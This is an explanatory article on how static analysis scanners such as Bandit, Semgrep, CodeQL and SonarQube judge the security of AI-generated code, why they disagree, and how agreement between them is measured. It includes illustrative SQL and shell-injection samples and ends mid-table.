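# Disagreement between static analysis tools scanning the same AI-generated code

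## Static scanners and the insecure-code rate

Some of the code that large language models write has security flaws. Systematic attempts to measure how often began with *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), a study of GitHub's coding assistant Copilot. Such studies usually report one percentage, the share of a model's programs that are insecure. To calculate it, researchers have to classify each program as secure or insecure, and there may be well over a thousand programs. Most use a static analysis tool, or scanner, which searches source code for security weaknesses without running it.

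### What goes in and what comes out

A scanner checks source files against a set of rules, each describing one weakness as a pattern in code. Wherever a rule matches, the scanner reports a finding, which records the rule, the location and the kind of weakness.

An example comes from Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*. They gave Copilot the start of a Python web page that takes orders for shares, and let it complete the rest. One completion, shortened and with some names changed, looks like this:

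```
1  @app.route('/buy_order', methods=['POST'])
2  def buy_stock():
3      name = request.form['stock_name']
4      amount = request.form['stock_quantity']
5      cursor = db.cursor()
6      cursor.execute("INSERT INTO stocks_bought VALUES ('{}', '{}')".format(name, amount))
7      db.commit()
```

The prompt already contained the lines that read the form, and Copilot added the database command in line 6. That line inserts whatever the visitor typed directly into a command in SQL, the language of databases. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by their own SQL can change what the command does, an attack called SQL injection. Passing the values to the database separately, as parameters, prevents this. Majdinasab and colleagues used the scanner CodeQL for this prompt and counted 19 of Copilot's 27 distinct completions as vulnerable.

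Two scanners have a rule for this mistake. One is in Bandit's *B608*, the other in GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*. Going by that documentation, a match on line 6 gives these findings:

| | Bandit | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | B608 | py/sql-injection |
| Line | 6 | 6, with the path from the form field |
| Weakness | CWE-89 | CWE-89 |
| Severity | medium | error (8.8 out of 10) |
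| How far to trust the rule | medium confidence | high precision |

The two scanners' severity scales are largely unrelated. The only entry they share is the CWE number, which comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of software weakness types maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. CWE-89 is SQL injection, CWE-79 is cross-site scripting (letting a visitor insert code into a web page), and CWE-798 is a password or key written into the program. The catalogue is a tree with broad entries at the top and specific ones at the bottom, so one flaw can fall under several numbers. Pearce and colleagues describe a C program that takes the length of a shopping list from the user and reserves that much memory without checking the value. They place the flaw under CWE-20 (improper input validation), the narrower CWE-1284 and possibly the still narrower CWE-789. It could also fall under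 CWE-400 (uncontrolled use of resources).

*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) surveys 246 static security analyzers from the research literature. It uses "weakness" for a kind of defect and "vulnerability" for an instance of it that an attacker can exploit in a particular system. The survey found that what these tools detect is rarely exploitable. Studies of generated code tend to use the two words interchangeably, and Pearce and colleagues set exploitability aside from the start. A report that 40% of programs are vulnerable usually means that 40% contain a recognisable weakness.

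### Four scanners

Four scanners turn up again and again in this literature.

*Bandit* is a free scanner, only for Python, that is meant to find common security mistakes quickly, one file at a time. It began in the security project of OpenStack, a cloud software effort, and PyCQA, a group that maintains Python code-checking tools, later took it over.

Semgrep, made by the company of the same name, supports more than 30 languages and is used to find bugs, detect security weaknesses and enforce coding standards. The company offers a free Community Edition and a commercial product, Semgrep Code, which adds analyses such as tracing data from one file into another.

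CodeQL is GitHub's static analysis tool and supports languages including Python, Java, JavaScript, C++ and C#. GitHub calls CodeQL's rules "queries" and groups them into query suites. Users can also write new queries to search a codebase for other weaknesses.

SonarQube, SonarSource's automated code review tool, reports ordinary bugs and hard-to-maintain code as well as security weaknesses. It supports several languages, which vary by edition, according to SonarSource's *Supported languages*.

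### From prompts to a percentage

Details differ from study to study, but the usual pipeline runs as follows.

1. The researchers assemble a set of prompts. Each prompt describes a small programming job in which a careless solution would contain one particular weakness, the target weakness of that task.
2. They send every prompt to the model, often several times, because the same prompt can yield different code. Each program that comes back is one sample.
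3. They discard samples that do not compile or parse, and in many cases duplicates too.
4. They run a scanner over the remaining samples with a chosen set of rules.
5. They count the samples with at least one finding that matters under the terms of the study.
6. They divide and publish.

The last step gives the insecure-code rate:

insecure-code rate = (samples judged insecure ÷ all valid samples) × 100%

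A study's oracle is whatever judges which samples count as insecure in the numerator of the insecure-code rate. It can be a human reviewer, an attack that researchers try on the running program, another language model, or a scanner. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) uses the phrase "evaluation oracles" for scanners in this role. A scanner's flag rate is the share of samples it flags. When a scanner is the only oracle, the flag rate and the insecure-code rate are the same number, but readers see it labeled only as the insecure-code rate.

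The formula is simple, but both of its terms depend on choices that are easy to miss in a paper. For the numerator, a study can count every finding, only findings for the target weakness, or only findings above some severity. The choice of severity threshold can change the result, as it does with Bandit's *B602*, a rule about Python programs that start other programs through a command shell. If the command is a fixed string with no special characters, Bandit still reports a finding under CWE-78 (command injection), but with low severity and a message that the call "seems safe". If the program builds the command from variables, the severity is high. A researcher who counts every finding calls both samples insecure, while one who starts at medium severity calls only the second one insecure.

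The denominator of the insecure-code rate, the number of valid programs, also varies between studies. Pearce and colleagues had 25 valid programs for a prompt about logging a user in. Two years later, Majdinasab and colleagues used the same prompt and had one left after removing broken code and duplicates. Their test for duplicates was stricter because it ignored differences in variable names.

### Copilot in 2021

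Pearce and colleagues set the pattern for much of the later work, but their results are now out of date. In August 2021 they tested the technical preview of Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's Codex models, and programmers have long since moved on to other systems.

"Asleep at the Keyboard?" tested Copilot on 89 scenarios, each an unfinished program to complete, and requested up to 25 completions per scenario. Discarding those that would not compile left 1,689 programs. The largest part of the experiment covered 18 weaknesses from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous, with three scenarios for each, in Python or C. Of its 1,084 programs, 477 (44%) contained the target weakness. A second part varied the wording of a single SQL task in 17 ways (152 of 407 programs vulnerable), and a third asked for hardware designs in Verilog (56 of 198). The paper gives an overall figure of 40.73%, but the three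 counts add up to 685 programs, or 40.6%. The difference is too small to matter, and most later citations round to 40%.

The researchers used CodeQL to check for weaknesses when it had a suitable query or they could write one, and they read the other programs themselves. Summing the rows of their results gives 1,221 programs checked by CodeQL, about 72% of the total, and 468 checked by the researchers, including all the Verilog. They chose CodeQL because it could scan for a wider range of weaknesses than other tools, and remarked that testing one GitHub product with another seemed fair.

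Several of Pearce and colleagues' decisions lowered the insecure-code rate. They counted a program as vulnerable only if it definitely contained the weakness, so a completion that built a dangerous SQL string but ended before using it counted as safe. They also checked each program only for its target weakness, though CodeQL's standard suite for Python covered 153 properties at the time. A login page with both an injectable query and badly stored passwords would count once, or not at all if its scenario targeted a different weakness. They acknowledge that many of the files had more than one kind of flaw.

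The scanner also influenced which weaknesses the researchers tested. They excluded seven of the 25 on MITRE's list, generally because CodeQL could not detect them, because the evidence lay outside the file, or because the problem was more one of architecture than of code. These exclusions were sensible, but they mean that the 40% figure describes weaknesses chosen partly because one tool could detect them. A group that started with a different scanner might have ended up with a different list. The researchers spot-checked results for the remaining weaknesses by hand, but warned that CodeQL might still have marked some safe programs as vulnerable.

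### The practice since

Since then, researchers have done less manual inspection but have kept using scanners. Firouzi and Ghafari, who also checked two scanners against human labels, reviewed the papers that leading software engineering venues published in 2025 and found nine on the quality or security of generated code. Eight of the nine used a scanner, and four had no manual inspection.

CodeQL appears in five of the nine studies and SonarQube in three. Bandit appears in five according to Firouzi and Ghafari's overview of the studies, but in four according to their list of security checkers, which separately lists a study where Bandit helped prepare the model's input. Every study with Bandit also used CodeQL. The three with SonarQube examine code quality in general, including security. Semgrep, though popular among programmers, appears in none of the nine. Nine papers is a small sample,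 and the survey leaves out security conferences and earlier years, where the mix of tools may well be different. Still, the list suggests that scanners play more than a minor part.

Even studies that name their scanners can differ in how they count insecure samples. Gong and colleagues, in one of the nine, combined CodeQL, Bandit and human review, and called a sample vulnerable if any of the three flagged it. Tony and colleagues ran the same two scanners, then had people remove the false warnings. Combining results as Gong and colleagues did can only add to the number of insecure samples a single scanner would find, while removing false warnings reduces the count. Firouzi and Ghafari also complain that papers with a manual step rarely report how often the people and the tools disagreed, which readers need to know to judge the tools.

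The replication by Majdinasab and colleagues gives an early reason to doubt that all competent scanners would give about the same answer for the same code. They repeated the Python part of the 2021 experiment with a 2023 version of Copilot and reported that the share of vulnerable programs had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%. Improvements to Copilot probably explain part of the drop, since GitHub had announced in February 2023 that Copilot would filter out some common insecure patterns. But the researchers had also moved from CodeQL 2.5.7 to 2.12.4, so the change in scanner version may explain part of it too.

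For passwords written into the program (CWE-798), the effects of the two changes cannot be separated. Pearce and colleagues found 23 vulnerable programs out of 65, using a query they wrote themselves. That query no longer ran on the newer CodeQL, so Majdinasab and colleagues used another that covered the same weakness, and it flagged none of 47 programs. GitHub's new filter targeted this mistake, but Majdinasab and colleagues name the change in CodeQL as one reason for the drop. They did not run the new query on the old programs, which would have shown how much of the drop was due to the scanner.

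Different scanners, like different versions of the same scanner, can disagree about the same code. In an issue that a user filed with GitHub, Bandit's rule B608 flagged a Python function as open to SQL injection, while CodeQL's query for the same weakness reported nothing. A person wrote that function, and one function proves little about rates. But a study of generated code adds up hundreds of such results, so its percentage of insecure code might change if the same samples were run through a different scanner.

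## How agreement between two scanners is calculated

Researchers measure agreement between two scanners by running both on the same samples and comparing their findings. The result depends on what they count as a match and on the formula they use to calculate a score from the matches.

### Line, weakness or verdict

To count a result as agreement, a researcher can require that both scanners flag the same line, that they report the same CWE number anywhere in the same file, or only that they flag the same sample, for any reason.

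A real function shows how much this matters. Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, tested six scanners on C programs with known vulnerabilities. One of the vulnerabilities is in a 22-line function from Libxml2, a library for reading XML files, which makes a copy of a string. Line 3 calculates how much memory the copy needs. That calculation can overflow and give too small a number, in which case the program writes past the end of the memory it reserved. None of the six scanners flagged line 3, but three of them flagged later lines:

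| Line | What the line does | Flawfinder | CodeQL | Commercial scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | calculates the size (the actual mistake) | – | – | – |
| 6 | reserves the memory | – | CWE-401 | CWE-401 |
| 18 | copies the string | CWE-120 | CWE-120 | CWE-676 |
| 19 | returns the copy | – | CWE-401 | – |

CWE-401 is failing to release memory, CWE-120 is copying data without checking its size, and CWE-676 is using a dangerous function. Flawfinder is a free scanner that searches C code for risky patterns. The researchers do not name the commercial scanner.

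If this function were a sample in a study of generated code, Flawfinder and the commercial scanner would agree on the verdict, since both flag it. They would also agree on line 18, but not on any CWE number. CodeQL and the commercial scanner give the same CWE number for line 6 but different numbers for line 18. Lipp and colleagues accept all of these findings as correct signs of the same vulnerability.

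Comparing findings by line tends to understate agreement. Scanners usually flag a place where a mistake could do damage, and one mistake can do damage in several places, so two scanners can flag the same mistake on different lines. Lipp and colleagues compared whole functions for this reason. They could check that choice on 111 vulnerabilities, and in 106 the mistake and the damage were in the same function. Their results still depended heavily on what they counted as a match. The best scanner missed 47% of 192 vulnerabilities when any finding in any affected function was enough, and 80% when every affected function needed a finding of the right class.

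Comparing verdicts can overstate agreement. If one scanner flags a sample for a hard-coded password and the other flags it for SQL injection, their verdicts agree even though they found different weaknesses. The verdict is still the right unit for testing whether the insecure-code rate depends on the scanner, because the rate is a count of samples. But in a study that counts only the target weakness, the verdict depends on the CWE number of each finding, so the researcher has to match CWE numbers anyway.

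### Matching CWE numbers

The CWE catalogue is a tree, so two scanners can label the same flaw at different levels. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java*, ran seven security scanners on 165 real programs, each with one known vulnerability. For one path traversal flaw (CWE-22), where an attacker supplies a file name that leads outside the intended folder, CodeQL reported CWE-29, a narrower entry for one form of path traversal. If a second scanner reported CWE-22 for the same flaw, exact matching of CWE numbers would count the two results as a disagreement.

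The usual remedy is to trace both CWE numbers up the hierarchy to a class they share. Lipp and colleagues give the example of releasing the same memory twice (CWE-415) and using memory after its release (CWE-416). Both belong to CWE-825, which in turn belongs to the top-level class CWE-664, "Improper Control of a Resource Through its Lifetime". Lipp and colleagues matched findings by top-level class, as did Li and colleagues, who used ten such classes.

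Top-level classes are very broad, though. CWE-664 also takes in path traversal and unsafe deserialization (rebuilding program objects from untrusted data), and it covers more than 100 of the 165 vulnerabilities that Li and colleagues used. Two findings can share this class and have almost nothing to do with each other. The researchers knew this and went back over the matches by hand, keeping only those where the specific weakness was right. Their counts for Semgrep and CodeQL show what each requirement costs:

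| What counts as a detection | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| Any finding in a vulnerable file | 60 | 24 |
| A finding of the right class in a vulnerable file | 31 | 15 |
| Any finding in a vulnerable method | 37 | 20 |
| A finding of the right class in a vulnerable method | 17 | 13 |
| The same, with the specific weakness right | 9 | 11 |

(In Java, a method is a function inside a class.) Semgrep is far ahead by the loosest count and slightly behind by the strictest. These counts compare each scanner with known vulnerabilities, but anyone comparing two scanners with each other must also choose how strictly to count matches.

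Some rules carry more than one CWE number. Li and colleagues list 1,065 rules for CodeQL, but their counts for the ten classes add up to 1,113, so some rules must fall under more than one class. A researcher has to decide whether two findings match when they share one number or only when their full lists are the same. A researcher can also easily count a finding with three numbers as three findings by accident.

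Other rules have no CWE number. Three members of Li's team independently assigned numbers to the rules of SpotBugs, one of the Java scanners, and settled conflicts by majority vote. *A Comprehensive Study on Quality Assurance Tools for Java* (2023) describes a stricter procedure, in which all three people assigning a label had to agree on it, and notes that the result is limited by what those people knew. Lipp and colleagues wrote to the developers of two scanners when the documentation was missing or unclear. Dropping findings without a number is easier, but if such a finding is the only one in a sample, the sample is counted as unflagged, and the researcher's handling of the data can create an apparent disagreement between scanners.

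### The two-by-two table

Once the researcher has settled on verdicts, every sample falls into one of four cells:

| | Scanner B flags it | Scanner B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Scanner A flags it** | a (both) | b (only A) |
| **Scanner A does not** | c (only B) | d (neither) |

The total number of samples is N = a + b + c + d. Scanner A's flag rate is p_A = (a + b) ÷ N, and scanner B's is p_B = (a + c) ÷ N. Studies summarise the table with one or more of three measures.

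Percent agreement is the share of samples on which the verdicts match:

percent agreement = (a + d) ÷ N × 100%

Jaccard overlap leaves out the samples that neither scanner flagged. Of the samples that at least one scanner flagged, it gives the share that both did:

Jaccard overlap = a ÷ (a + b + c)

Cohen's kappa corrects percent agreement for chance. Two scanners that flagged samples at random would still agree on some of them. The expected share is the probability that both flag a sample plus the probability that neither does:

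p_e = p_A × p_B + (1 − p_A) × (1 − p_B)

With p_o for the observed agreement, (a + d) ÷ N, kappa is:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Kappa is the scanners' agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 1 when the scanners agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

An invented example shows how agreement measures capture differences that flag rates alone miss. Two scanners check the same 100 samples, and each flags 20. The first column shows the result if they flag no samples in common, the middle column shows the result expected if their verdicts are unrelated, and the last column shows the result if they flag the same 20.

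| | No overlap | Unrelated | Full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Only A | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| Only B | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| Neither | 60 | 64 | 80 |
| Flag rates of A and B | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% |
| Percent agreement | 60% | 68% | 100% |
| Jaccard overlap | 0 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Kappa | −0.25 | 0 | 1 |

For the first column, p_e is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32 = −0.25. That is the lowest possible kappa when both scanners flag 20%.

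In all three cases, a study that used either scanner would report that 20% of the code is insecure. In the first case, though, the two scanners would flag entirely different programs. Matching flag rates are therefore weak evidence that two scanners agree. They only limit the overlap, which can be no larger than the smaller flag rate and no smaller than the sum of the two rates minus 100%. If two scanners each flag 60% of the samples, their flags must overlap on at least 20% of the samples, whereas if each flags 20%, they may not overlap at all.

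### When both scanners rarely flag anything

In the first column of the example, the scanners flagged none of the same samples, but percent agreement is still 60% because both left the same 60% of samples unflagged. This problem gets worse as findings get rarer. If each scanner flagged two samples out of 100, with no overlap, percent agreement would be 96%.

The next table holds percent agreement at 90% and varies how often the scanners flag a sample, again with 100 invented samples:

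| Flag rate of each scanner | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | Percent agreement | Jaccard overlap | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 90% | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 5% | 0 | 5 | 5 | 90 | 90% | 0 | −0.05 |

The scanners disagree about ten samples in every row. Those ten are a small part of the flagged samples in the top row and all of them in the bottom row.

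The same thing happens with human judges. Hermann and colleagues had two people independently decide which papers belonged in their survey of static analyzers. In the first batches of titles, the two agreed 88.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.558. On a first batch of 50 abstracts, they agreed 86% of the time, but kappa was higher, at 0.685. A likely reason is that only 920 of 6,661 papers passed the title stage, while 422 of those 920 passed the abstract stage. Two people who rejected most titles would often have agreed by chance.

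Kappa depends heavily on individual samples when scanners flag very few of them. When two scanners each flag two samples in 100, kappa is −0.02 if they share neither, 0.49 if they share one and 1 if they share both. One shared sample therefore changes kappa by about half the distance between chance agreement (0) and perfect agreement (1). A kappa from a small study with few findings needs to be reported with the four counts behind it (samples flagged by both scanners, only the first, only the second and neither), or at least with a margin of error.

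A low kappa can also mean that one scanner is stricter than the other. Suppose scanner A flags 10 of 100 samples, and scanner B flags those 10 and 30 more. Percent agreement is 70%, Jaccard overlap is 0.25 and kappa is 0.29, even though B flags every sample that A flags. The four counts show this because the "only A" cell is zero, but none of the three measures can distinguish this case from one where each scanner flags many samples that the other does not.

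Jaccard overlap is the only measure that makes much sense for single findings. Percent agreement and kappa also require counting the places that neither scanner flagged, which include nearly every line of a program. In the Libxml2 function, Flawfinder and the commercial scanner differ on one line out of 22, so their percent agreement by line is 95%, although they both flagged only one of the two lines that either flagged.

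### Scanners on human-written code

Researchers compared static analysis tools before language models wrote much code. In *A Critical Comparison on Six Static Analysis Tools*, Lenarduzzi, Lujan and colleagues (2021) ran six tools on 47 open-source Java projects and collected 13.6 million warnings. Two of the researchers then judged a random sample of 367 to 384 warnings from each tool to estimate its precision, the share of its warnings that were correct.

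| Tool | Warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Checkstyle | 9,686,813 | 86% |
| PMD | 3,380,493 | 52% |
| SonarQube | 418,433 | 18% |
| FindBugs | 33,704 | 57% |
| Better Code Hub | 27,888 | 29% |
| Coverity Scan | 7,431 | 37% |

The tools almost never flagged the same lines. The researchers first counted two warnings as a match only if the lines of one lay completely within the lines of the other. Across all pairs of tools that report line numbers, they found 17,977 matches out of 4.4 million possible ones, or 0.4%. Relaxing the requirement to 70% added only 48 matches, so strict matching does not explain the low agreement. No match involved more than two tools.

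For each pair of tools, Lenarduzzi and colleagues divided the number of matches by the number of warnings from the tool that produced fewer, which gives higher percentages than Jaccard overlap. FindBugs and PMD had the highest agreement, with 3,161 matches, or 9.4% of FindBugs's warnings. Their Jaccard overlap would be about 0.09%, because PMD produced a hundred times as many warnings as FindBugs. The overall figure of 0.4% is also heavily weighted toward one pair, Checkstyle and PMD, which accounts for three quarters of the 4.4 million possible matches.

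The paper reports 18,598 matches at class level (0.417%), hardly more than at line level, even though two warnings need only fall in the same Java class to match. This count consists of the line-level matches plus 621 that involve Coverity Scan, for which the researchers could not get line numbers. Agreement by class could therefore be much higher than the paper suggests.

Most of these warnings are unrelated to security. Checkstyle's most common warning, with four million instances, was about indentation, which helps explain the tool's high precision. Of SonarQube's 413 rules, 34 concerned vulnerabilities, and two of PMD's 305 rules concerned security. The study is good evidence that general code checkers look for different things, but much weaker evidence about whether two security scanners would agree on a program.

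Later comparisons of security scanners also found little overlap, though more than 0.4%. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) reports on eight scanners and a suite of synthetic test programs. No more than four of the scanners could identify the same type of weakness, and most of the types they covered could be identified by only one.

Together, the seven Java scanners that Li and colleagues tested, in versions from around 2022, found 48 of the 165 real vulnerabilities. Two or more scanners found 19 of the 48. The four scanners that did best in combination (CodeQL, Semgrep, SpotBugs with a security plugin, and Horusec) found 45. Of these, 34 appeared in only one scanner's results, nine in two, two in three, and none in all four.

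Percent agreement would make the same results look consistent. CodeQL found 11 of the 165 vulnerabilities and Semgrep found nine, so even if they found none of the same ones, they would agree on 145, or 88%. Most of that agreement consists of shared mistakes, because all seven scanners missed 117 of the vulnerabilities.

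## Why scanners reach different verdicts on the same code

Scanners analyse code in different ways, and their rules cover different mistakes. A small invented example shows how both lead to disagreement. A prompt asks a model for a Python function that compresses a folder, and the model writes:

```
1  import subprocess
2
3  def archive(folder):
4      subprocess.run("tar -czf backup.tar.gz " + folder, shell=True)
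```

Line 4 is open to command injection (CWE-78) because `shell=True` makes Python pass the whole command to the shell, which treats anything after a semicolon as a new command. If `folder` contains `photos; rm -rf ~`, the shell compresses the photos and then deletes the user's home directory.

Whether an attacker can do this depends on who supplies the folder name, and the function alone doesn't settle that. In a second version, part of a website that uses the Python framework Django, the name comes from whoever sends the request:

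```
1   import subprocess
2   from django.http import HttpResponse
3   from django.urls import path
4
5   def archive(request):
6       folder = request.POST.get("folder", "")
7       subprocess.run("tar -czf backup.tar.gz " + folder, shell=True)
8       return HttpResponse("Done")
9
10  urlpatterns = [path("archive", archive)]
```

### The shell command in four scanners

Bandit parses a Python file into a syntax tree, in which each function call is a node with its arguments attached, and runs its rules on the nodes. The rule for this call is B602, which gives fixed commands low severity and other commands high severity. In Bandit 1.7.9, a command counts as fixed only if it is a string written directly in the call. B602 doesn't trace where `folder` comes from, so it gives both versions of `archive` the same high-severity finding. Even a harmless fixed command gets high severity if the programmer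 stores it in a variable first. B602 reports nothing for `subprocess.run(args=command, shell=True)`, because it looks for the command only among unnamed arguments.

Semgrep's rules look like code with blanks in it. As of April 2024, the rule in Semgrep's *python.lang.security.audit.subprocess-shell-true.subprocess-shell-true* consisted of two patterns:

```
pattern:      subprocess.$FUNC(..., shell=True, ...)
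pattern-not:  subprocess.$FUNC("...", shell=True, ...)
```

`$FUNC` stands for any function name, `...` for any arguments and `"..."` for any fixed string. Semgrep reports a call that matches the upper pattern unless it also matches the lower one, so it reports both versions of `archive`. When the command is a fixed string, this rule reports nothing, while Bandit's B602 reports a low-severity finding.

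Semgrep also has a taint mode for rules that trace data through a program. A taint rule lists sources, where untrusted data enters, and sinks, where that data could do damage, and it matches only if data can get from a source to a sink. Semgrep's *python.django.security.injection.command.subprocess-injection.subprocess-injection* is a taint rule for user input that reaches a subprocess call in a Django application. It should match the web version, where the request is the source and the shell call is the sink. The plain function has no request, so the rule has no source to trace from.

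CodeQL builds a database of the program's parts and their relationships, then runs queries on it. The default suite includes a query for this mistake, documented in GitHub's *Uncontrolled command line*, which searches for a path along which user input can reach a command. GitHub's example of unsafe code is a Django function much like the web version here. CodeQL should report the web version, with a path from line 6 to line 7, and should report nothing for the plain function.

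A different CodeQL query might flag the plain function. The example of bad code in GitHub's *Unsafe shell command constructed from library input* is a function, `download`, that adds its parameter to a `wget` command, just as `archive` adds its parameter to a `tar` command. The query treats the parameters of library functions as possible attacker input, because programs that use the library may pass on whatever their own users type. Only the two larger suites include this query, and even they may miss the function. GitHub's *Module Setuptools* defines library input as a parameter of a public function exported by a library that uses the packaging tool setuptools. If the query relies on this definition, it won't flag a standalone, unpackaged file of generated code, even if the file contains the same mistake as GitHub's example.

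SonarQube divides its security results into vulnerabilities, which need a fix, and security hotspots, which are sensitive code that a person should review. Its taint analysis has been a feature of the paid editions. A paid edition should therefore report the web version as a vulnerability, while the free edition can at most mark the shell call as a hotspot. A study that used the free edition could record both versions as secure if it counted only vulnerabilities, or both as insecure if it also counted hotspots.

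For the other three scanners, the documentation gives these expected results:

| Scanner and rule | Plain function | Web version |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, B602 | high severity | high severity |
| Semgrep, pattern rule | finding | finding |
| Semgrep, Django taint rule | – | finding |
| CodeQL, default suite | – | finding |
| CodeQL, larger suites | finding if it is part of a library | finding |

On a benchmark of only plain functions like this one, Bandit would report an insecure-code rate of 100% and CodeQL's default suite would report 0%. If the benchmark used web versions instead, both would report 100%.

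### Weaknesses without a rule

If a scanner has no rule for a weakness, it counts every sample with that weakness as secure. *DeVAIC* (Cotroneo, De Luca and Liguori, 2024), which presents a scanner for generated Python code, reports that CodeQL's Python queries cover 44 CWE entries. The paper's scanner takes some of its rules from SecurityEval, a collection of 130 Python samples with 75 types of weakness. Even if all 44 entries were among those 75 types, 31 types would have no CodeQL query of their own. A query for a broad CWE entry may catch some of the narrower weaknesses below it, but a researcher can't assume that it does.

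Researchers can avoid gaps in a scanner's coverage by testing only weaknesses it covers, as Pearce and colleagues largely did, or by adding rules. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing a small part of a model's parameters makes it write safer code. The study used 29 official CodeQL queries and 12 that earlier researchers had written for particular benchmark tasks, which together covered 26 CWE entries in Python, C and C++. Someone who scanned the same samples with only the official queries would miss any weakness that only the other 12 can detect.

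A scanner's rule for a CWE entry may also cover only some forms of the weakness. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) ran the scanners CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer on Python code from several models. One set of samples came from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which they had trained with SafeCoder, a method for making generated code safer, and tested on the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a general programming benchmark. In that set, Bearer reported CWE-327, the use of a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm, 200 times. If each finding was in a different sample, this weakness appeared in about half of the roughly 395 samples that Bearer flagged. A scanner with a narrower definition of risky cryptography could give a much lower rate for the same code.

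On the same samples, Bandit reported nothing under CWE-328 (weak hashing) or CWE-916 (password hashes that are too quick to compute), where at least one other scanner had findings. Bandit may lack rules for these weaknesses, or it may report the same code under another number, such as CWE-327. A researcher who compares CWE numbers without looking at the code can't tell which explanation is right.

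### Samples without an untrusted entry point

Many benchmark tasks require a single function that takes all its input through parameters. Taint analysis needs a source of untrusted data, such as a web request, and a function like the plain version of `archive` doesn't have one. Pattern rules can still match because they don't need a source.

Missing entry points, such as web request handlers, probably explain part of a large gap in the results of Dai and colleagues. On the BigCodeBench samples from Qwen2.5-Coder with SafeCoder, CodeQL flagged 1.2%, Bandit 25.2% and Bearer 34.7%. But the researchers didn't measure how much of the gap comes from missing entry points, and differences in rule coverage or in the severity of counted findings would have the same effect. A direct test would be to wrap each function in a web request handler, scan it again and count CodeQL's new findings.

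Missing entry points can't explain everything that CodeQL misses. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements for Java* (Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee, 2026) tested it on complete Java projects written by people. The projects contained 81 known vulnerabilities of the kinds that the ten queries it studied look for, and CodeQL found seven. Those queries produced the most false positives, so caution about reporting doesn't explain the low number either. Whole projects are harder to analyse than short functions in other ways, but the result suggests that adding a web request to every sample wouldn't be enough to make CodeQL find every weakness.

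Generated samples sometimes lack other context, such as the lines that import a library. Cotroneo and colleagues give an example that calls `yaml.load`, an unsafe way to read a data file, without importing the `yaml` library. CodeQL and Bandit reported nothing, and Semgrep also missed the weakness. A likely reason is that a rule needs the import to recognise which library a function belongs to. The researchers instead say that a scanner can't build a syntax tree without the import, which is doubtful because Python code with a missing import still parses.

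Bandit's source code shows that a missing import can change a finding without removing it. If a program imports `run` from `subprocess` and then calls `run(command, shell=True)`, Bandit works out the function's full name, and rule B602 reports high severity with high confidence. Without the import, Bandit can't connect `run` with `subprocess`, so the call falls under B604, which covers any other function with the shell turned on and reports medium severity with low confidence. The command is equally dangerous in both cases, but the missing import can change whether the sample passes a study's threshold.

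### Code that does not compile

CodeQL has usually needed to compile C and C++ code to build its database, although GitHub has since added a way to scan these languages without a build. Code written by people can also fail to compile. Sajadi and colleagues started with 213 vulnerabilities in Java projects but got CodeQL reports for only 167, because the other project versions didn't build or produced no report.

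Researchers can drop generated samples that don't compile or count them as clean. Sun and colleagues drop them, which is the usual practice. Counting them as clean keeps the denominator larger and makes the model look safer. A scanner that doesn't need to compile the code can also flag some of these samples, which gives a third rate.

Suppose a model writes 100 C programs, of which 20 don't compile. CodeQL flags 24 of the 80 that do. A pattern scanner flags the same 24 and also 10 of the broken ones:

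| Method | Flagged | Denominator | Insecure-code rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, broken samples dropped | 24 | 80 | 30% |
| CodeQL, broken samples counted as clean | 24 | 100 | 24% |
| Pattern scanner, all samples | 34 | 100 | 34% |

The two scanners agree on all 80 programs that both could analyse, which gives a kappa of 1. If the researcher counts the 20 programs that CodeQL could not analyse as clean, kappa over all 100 falls to 0.76, and all of the apparent disagreement comes from those 20. A fair comparison uses the same samples for both scanners and reports the number of failures separately.

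Useless code can remain in a comparison after broken code has been dropped. Dai and colleagues describe a task for which DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, steered towards safer code by a method called CodeGuard+, produced only import lines and a function declaration. A sample like this passes every scanner because there is nothing in it to flag. It counts as a sample that neither scanner flagged, which lowers both flag rates and raises percent agreement.

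### Suites, severity and confidence

Researchers who use the same version of the same scanner can still run different rules. According to GitHub's *CodeQL query help for Python*, the default suite is the smallest. The `security-extended` suite adds security queries with slightly lower precision and severity, and `security-and-quality` adds maintainability and reliability queries to those. One of CodeQL's Python queries warns that `import *`, which loads everything from a module, may cause name clashes. A researcher who ran the largest suite and counted every finding could classify a program as insecure because it uses `import *`.

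Severity thresholds can also change which findings are counted. GitHub gives the query for user input in commands a security severity of 9.8 out of 10, and the one for library input 6.3. If a study counted only findings of 7 or higher, it would exclude the library query's findings, even if the researchers had chosen a suite that includes that query.

Small changes to a call can change the severity Bandit assigns to it. The results in the table below come from the source code of Bandit 1.7.9. The last three columns show the verdict if a study counts every finding, only those of at least medium severity, or only those of high severity.

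| Call | Bandit's finding | All | Medium and up | High only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `subprocess.run("tar -czf backup.tar.gz " + folder, shell=True)` | B602, high | insecure | insecure | insecure |
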